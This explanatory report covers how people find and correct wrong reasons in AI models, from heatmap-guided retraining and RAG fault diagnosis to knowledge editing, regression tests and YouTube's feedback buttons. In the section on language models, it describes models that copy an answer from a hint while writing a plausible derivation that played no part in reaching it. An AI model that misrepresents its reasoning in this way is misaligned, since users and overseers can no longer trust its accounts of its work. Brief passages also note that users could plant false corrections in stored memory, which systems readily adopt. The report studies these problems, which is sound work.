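The software produces its reasons with LIME, which repeatedly hides or changes parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Teso and Kersting tested the extra examples on pictures of clothing with decoy patches. Without corrections, the network's test accuracy was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty method. Because a program supplied the corrections and marked every decoy perfectly, the test doesn't show how much corrections from busy people would help.

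### The sugar beet network

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied the idea to a real research problem. They trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 99%. This was suspiciously high, because some infected leaves had no visible symptoms. Heatmaps showed that for infected samples the network focused on the agar gel under the pieces of leaf. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently.

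A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for the network's answer. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of Ross's penalty. The retrained network relied on the leaf, often on disease spots it had not used before, and its accuracy fell to 95%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the retrained network.

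The researchers had no images free of the problem, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform filling. With one filling, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With another, the original scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%. The images were artificial, but the results suggest that the original network's 99% depended heavily on the gel.

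The correction was less successful for a network trained on ordinary colour images. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty completely stopped it from using the background. Those images contain less information about the leaf, so the network may have had too little other information to use. The biologist also gave one general rule about the background instead of correcting images one by one, and that rule could not stop the network from relying on the wrong features within the leaf.

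### When the explanation is false

All these methods assume that the displayed reasons are the ones the model used. For EluciDebug this is nearly true by design, because the words and bars come straight from the classifier's formula. A heatmap or LIME explanation of a neural network is a separate estimate of the model's reasons, and it can be wrong. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that users may then spend time correcting a fault that is in the explanation but not in the model.

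A false explanation can also mislead people about whether to trust the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions in three versions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they did not.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on dog photographs and X-rays to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then tested whether several kinds of explanation exposed the fault. Some exposed it when the researchers already knew what to look for and the mark was easy to see, but these were much less effective for the blur. Heatmap methods also sometimes pointed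 to a mark that a sound model was not using. In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, no explanation helped participants who had not been warned about the marks. Only one method helped those who had been warned, and only when the marks were visible.

One reply, from Ross and colleagues, is that the penalty does not depend on an outside estimate because it uses the model's own slopes. They acknowledge, however, that a slope describes only small changes to an input. A network could be insensitive to a slightly paler tag and still change its answer when the tag disappears.

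Corrections could also improve a model's explanation without changing the model much. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tested this by correcting networks with one type of explanation and checking them with others. The table shows how strongly each explanation highlighted the decoy patch on handwritten digits. Grad-CAM, which Schramowski's team used for the sugar beet work, is a heatmap based on one of the network's last layers.

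| Explanation used for checking | No correction | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | 39% | 13% | 2% |
| LIME | 60% | 32% | 33% |

Each penalty almost removed the patch from the explanation it used but not from the others, so a clean result from that explanation alone is weak evidence that the model had changed. But the other explanations improved too, and test accuracy rose from 79% to 99% with the first penalty and to 97% with the second, so the models themselves had changed. On photographs of skin lesions, however, none of the six correction methods improved accuracy, even where the heatmaps looked cleaner. One method, CDEP, raised accuracy on the digits by 18 percentage points whether the user's marks were correct or arbitrary, so its success there evidently had little to do with the marks.

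Another approach is to build models whose reasons are easier to state. A heatmap that covers a red sports car does not show whether the colour or the type of car mattered. Teso, Stammer and colleagues describe concept-based models, which first estimate named concepts such as "red" and then decide from those alone. A user can therefore object to a particular concept. The model may still have learned a concept wrongly, and this can be hard to spot.

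The most direct check is to change the suspected input and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. This does not require trusting any explanation, but somebody has to suspect that input first. Explanations can help identify inputs to test. When Lapuschkin's team used software to group thousands of heatmaps by similarity, they found that a network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding around the picture, which people examining the heatmaps had missed.

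### Reasons in language models

A user can try to correct a chatbot's reasons by correcting the reasoning it writes out, but that text may not describe how it reached the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies models that take the answer from a hint but write a plausible derivation. It tests for this by removing the hint, and classes the original reasoning as a shortcut if the model then gets the question wrong. A user who corrected a step in that derivation would be changing text that the answer had not depended on.

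Where the written steps do matter, people first have to find the faulty one. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked solutions to mathematics problems. They located errors better with interactive displays than with a block of text, and best with a graph of the steps. The model then has to use the criticism. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that leading models struggled to do this on complex reasoning tasks, and proposed training them for it. The critic in that training is another model that has seen the solution, so it is more reliable than most users would be.

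Other researchers edit the model's internal features using a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the SHIFT method, people judge which features are irrelevant to a task and switch them off. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version. In the test, a classifier learns to predict people's professions from a language model's internal activity, using data in which profession is linked to gender. The software then finds the features most associated with gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on data without that link. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new way of training the autoencoder improved results on this test for Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters. These experiments correct a simple classifier attached to a small language model, not a chatbot's answers.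 The automated version also works only if someone has already identified gender as the wrong reason.

A model's internal features can reveal a wrong reason that nobody had identified. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's and found that one useful autoencoder feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. But a much simpler classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the researchers could have found the fault without the autoencoder.

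## Changing the system without retraining, and telling people what changed

Many faults can be repaired without retraining the model. Suppose a town council's chatbot searches the council's web pages and writes its answers from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It tells a resident of Mill Lane that the bins go out on Tuesday, but they go out on Thursday. The table shows six possible causes, each needing a different repair.

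| Where the fault lies | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The web page still gives the old day. | Correct the page. |
| Retrieval | The page is right, but the search returned last year's calendar. | Remove the old calendar or improve the search. |
| Prompt | The standing instructions tell the model always to name a day, even if the search finds nothing. | Let it answer that it does not know. |
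| Weights | The model received the right page and misread it. | Use another model, or train or edit this one. |
| Interface | The chat window never asked for the street, and Tuesday is right for most of the town. | Ask for the street first. |
| Use | A strike that morning moved the collection, and the web pages never cover same-day changes. | Send such questions to a phone line. |

### Finding the faulty part

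*Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes an order for the checks. The engineer first checks whether the model received the right information, as with the shop's email about the suitcase. If it did not, the engineer next checks what the model searched for. A search for "Mill Lane bin day" that doesn't return the right page suggests a fault in the search engine. A search for "Mill Road", a name that appears in neither the question nor the earlier results, suggests a fault in the model that wrote the query.

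Diagnosis is harder when a system searches several times, because an early mistake can show up much later. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested diagnosis by planting a fault at a known step, letting the system carry on, and checking whether automatic methods could find it. On questions that needed three searches, a method that looked for missing evidence located 91% of the faults planted at the first step and none of those planted later. It blamed the first step in 96% of all failures. Two other methods, one of them an LLM judge, located between 25% and 48% of the later faults. The samples were small, with 36 failures at the second step and 21 at the third, but an engineer would be unwise to rewrite part of a system based on such a diagnosis alone.

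A fault can also come from something not in the table. One of the bugs that affected Claude in August 2025 sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers then raised the share of one model's requests that were affected from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect the two. A dated list of every change, including those that nobody expects to affect answers, would make such connections easier to see.

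Barker and colleagues' division into model updates and ecosystem updates helps a team to consider repairs it might overlook. For the council, a model update could be a set of corrected answers to train on, a loss that penalises naming a day without evidence, or an edit to the weights. Barker and colleagues list four kinds of ecosystem update:

- documentation, such as a note that the chatbot does not know about strikes
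- the interface, such as a box for the street name
- accountability, such as naming the person who must check the calendar each March
- deployment, such as a rule that staff answer questions about missed medical-waste collections

Prompts can change a model's answers as much as parameters or training data can, but they are neither, so they don't fit neatly into either group. Barker and colleagues still recommend logging changes to prompts.

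### Documents and prompts

Correcting a web page takes minutes and helps both people who ask a system about it and people who read the page themselves. The correction may not reach a system that has processed its documents in advance and saved the result to avoid rereading them. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that such systems repeated outdated facts on most test items, even when given the correction. Corrections worked much better when they identified the question they answered, as in "The bin day for Mill Lane is Thursday," but the systems adopted false corrections worded this way nearly as readily. Rebuilding the saved version after each change is slower but doesn't depend on how the correction is worded.

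A change to the system prompt is just as quick and affects every conversation, so a bad change can make all of them worse. The instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the assistant less capable.

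### Storing corrections

A team can also save users' corrections and show them to the model when a similar question arrives. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, did this with GPT-3, whose weights they could not change. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and states how it understood it. Asked for a word similar to "good", it might answer "wood" and say that the question wants a word that sounds the same.
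2. The user corrects the stated understanding: "similar to" means "with a similar meaning".
3. The software stores the question with the correction.
4. When someone asks a similar question, the software finds the closest stored question and, if the match is good enough, adds its correction to the prompt.

The user only needs to know what the question meant, not the right answer. On questions about synonyms, opposites and other relations between words, GPT-3 interpreted 37% correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit, relevant or not, gave 80% and cost about three times as much. On unscrambling words, that cruder method did about as well as the memory (91% against 90%, up from 77% with neither).

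The gains were smaller when similar questions were worded differently. For moral judgements about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0%. In one failure, the model was judging a situation in which a person was pleased to find that an ex-girlfriend had become less pretty. The memory supplied a correction about looking at someone's social media, and the model approved, overlooking that the person was judging someone by their looks. Irrelevant corrections like this accounted for 18% of the misunderstandings the researchers sampled.

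These tests used a simulated user that never gave deliberately false feedback. Madaan and colleagues warn that real users could plant harmful corrections, disagree with one another or reveal personal information that the memory then repeats. They expected developers to use the memory between rounds of training and later train on its contents.

Later systems are more selective about what they store. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes software that separates users' comments into facts and general guidelines. *MindMemOS* (2026) does not store corrections that matter only to the current task. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests a correction before saving it and records when it applies. For example, if a database query for people aged "at least 18" leaves out those who are exactly 18, the system tries the corrected query, checks the result and stores the fix for "at least" questions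 only, because a question about people over 18 should keep the original comparison. This check works for databases and code, where a program can verify the result, but few complaints about a chatbot's advice can be checked this way.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. The edited model doesn't need to run a search when someone asks the question, but only someone with access to the weights can make the edit. Researchers usually check that the model gives the new answer, that it still does so when the question is rephrased, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

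These checks can miss serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, from bad, made 1,000 edits one after another with five combinations of model and method. Using the methods' published settings, three of the five fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while every edit still appeared successful. A gentler method left the MMLU score unchanged, so Anand looked for subtler effects by showing the model passages that contradicted what it remembered and measuring:

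ln [P(remembered answer) / P(answer in the passage)]

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a result of about 1.39, which means the model favours its memory, and reversing them gives −1.39, which means it favours the passage. Before the edits, the value varied widely between facts. Afterwards, its spread across unedited facts was 36% smaller, which Anand interprets as a loss of the ability to determine which documents to rely on. For the council's chatbot, that loss could matter more than the facts it had gained.

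Models edited with newer methods do better on ordinary tests. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 100 medical edits with an older method, MEMIT, left Llama models producing random punctuation, but a newer one, AlphaEdit, preserved most of their abilities. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its own method kept most scores close to the original after 10,000 edits. Its tests cover general knowledge and language understanding, so they would not reveal the problem that Anand found. Storing a correction outside the model is safer when the fact may change again, since someone can delete the correction.

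### Review, limits, rollback and withdrawal

A team that cannot repair a fault quickly can limit the damage by having people check answers before they go out. Checking every answer removes much of the point of automation, so the team needs to know which ones are risky. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that an update would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often. No sign was best for every update, so a team that checked only low-confidence answers would miss some of the new mistakes. Sheng and Lu also suggest sending risky questions back to the old model.

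Narrowing what a system may be used for takes effect as soon as people follow the new rule. People can miss a written warning, so it is more reliable to have the software refuse questions about same-day changes, though it may also refuse some harmless questions.

A rollback restores an earlier version and can be done before anyone understands the fault. In September 2025 Anthropic undid a change to one Claude model even though engineers could not reproduce the suspected bug on it. But a rollback also removes every improvement made since, and the old version may have the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Withdrawing the system stops its good answers as well as its bad ones. Withdrawal makes most sense when the system should not have been used for the task or no earlier version was safe.

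### From a report to a regression test

A regression test is a stored case that every new version must pass. To make one from the bin complaint, an engineer saves the question, the web pages that the model received, the settings and a statement of what a correct answer must contain, here "Thursday". The test should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. If it passes on the faulty version, it has not captured the fault. The engineer then adds differently worded questions, so that a repair that works only for the original wording will fail, and a similar case whose answer must not change, such as a street where Tuesday is correct. The engineer has to remove any personal details before adding the case to a permanent collection.

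Chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a fault is absent. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

Some reports lead to a test for a whole class of faults. After users received Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, Anthropic began checking for unexpected characters before each release. Old workarounds need tests too. One of the August 2025 bugs surfaced because engineers had removed a workaround from the previous December, believing they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

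If an LLM judge grades the tests, a new version of the judge can change the results even if the system hasn't changed. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant passages were to a search. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as human assessors for 55.8% of the passages in one collection, and GPT-5 Mini for 35.6%. With another prompt, the newer model did better. A team should keep the judge fixed, or compare a new one with human grades before using it.

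### When a better model breaks what worked

Suppose the council tests an old and a new model on 1,000 questions. The old one answers 900 correctly and the new one 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new model corrects 80 mistakes and makes 50 new ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

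compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

Here it is 850 ÷ 900, or 94.4%. A score of 100% would mean that the update had broken nothing.

New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people have learned where the old ones occur. In Bansal's example, a doctor has learned over a year that a program accurately predicts which elderly patients will return to hospital. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients, the group for which the doctor has learned to trust it.

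Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game. Paid participants judged 150 objects with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also decline the advice and have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. They could do well only by learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong. For some participants, an update halfway through raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. They earned more than those who kept the old AI if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but less if it did. The penalty was deliberately severe and the participants had no expertise, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

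Ordinary retraining does not protect compatibility. When the researchers retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 cases instead of 200, it became better at ranking patients by risk but was right on only 40% of the cases the old model had got right. They propose adding a penalty to the loss for errors on cases that the old model got right. In their tests, this raised compatibility considerably before accuracy fell much.

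A team can sometimes get a similar benefit without training by keeping part of the old system. In Irankhah and Arif (2026), *RAGFlip*, replacing a keyword search with a neural one increased the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959, out of 3,452. However, the neural search failed on 63 questions where the keyword search had succeeded. Merging the two lists of results reduced these failures to 12, but it also reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how much people rely on the answers they already get.

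### Telling people

Microsoft advises designers to tell users that their feedback has arrived, how the company will use it and whether anything will change immediately. A company can acknowledge feedback at once, but it has to investigate a problem before it can explain the cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status notices, shows one such delay. Users began reporting problems in early August. On September 12 Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, and on September 17 it declared the problems resolved and linked to a full explanation. There it also responded to a common suspicion by stating that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

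After the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems", although the models were not the cause.

Release notes matter most to people whose habits an update will disrupt. The doctor in Bansal's example needs to know that predictions for elderly patients have become less reliable, and a note that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% would not help. Even a clear notice may have little effect. When Anthropic made Claude Code reason less by default, it explained the change in the product and later added reminders that users could reverse it. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change.

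A reply can also explain why nothing will change. The council might tell a resident that it did not change an answer because the web page was right, and invite them to send evidence if they disagree. This takes staff time, but without it the resident cannot tell whether the council considered the complaint or never read it.

### Do the buttons work?

A company's reply is easier to believe if someone outside can check it. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) reports a large outside test of the controls that YouTube offers for unwanted recommendations. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to six groups. In five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals in four of those groups and did nothing in the fifth, the placebo group. The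 sixth group had no extra button.

The analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and counted the recommendation as bad if it resembled the rejected video. The table shows Mozilla's results. The last column is calculated as if someone in the placebo group had received 100 bad recommendations.

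| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Still received, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

All four signals had some effect, but even the most effective let through more than half of what people had tried to avoid. DataEthics reported that in a separate survey of 2,757 participants, 39.3% felt the controls had made no difference. One participant said that users "routinely have to prune things away".

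YouTube objected to the standard Mozilla used to judge the controls rather than to its measurements. A spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla had itself acknowledged that one click may not justify hiding every similar video, and that a person's later viewing may give YouTube reason to recommend more. The volunteers may have been unusually concerned about recommendations, but they were randomly assigned to groups, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

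YouTube's defence is strongest for the "Don't recommend channel" button, whose label states what it blocks. But someone who presses "Not interested" under a video about a gruesome injury could reasonably expect fewer videos about injuries. If the button was never meant to do that, YouTube could say so beside it.
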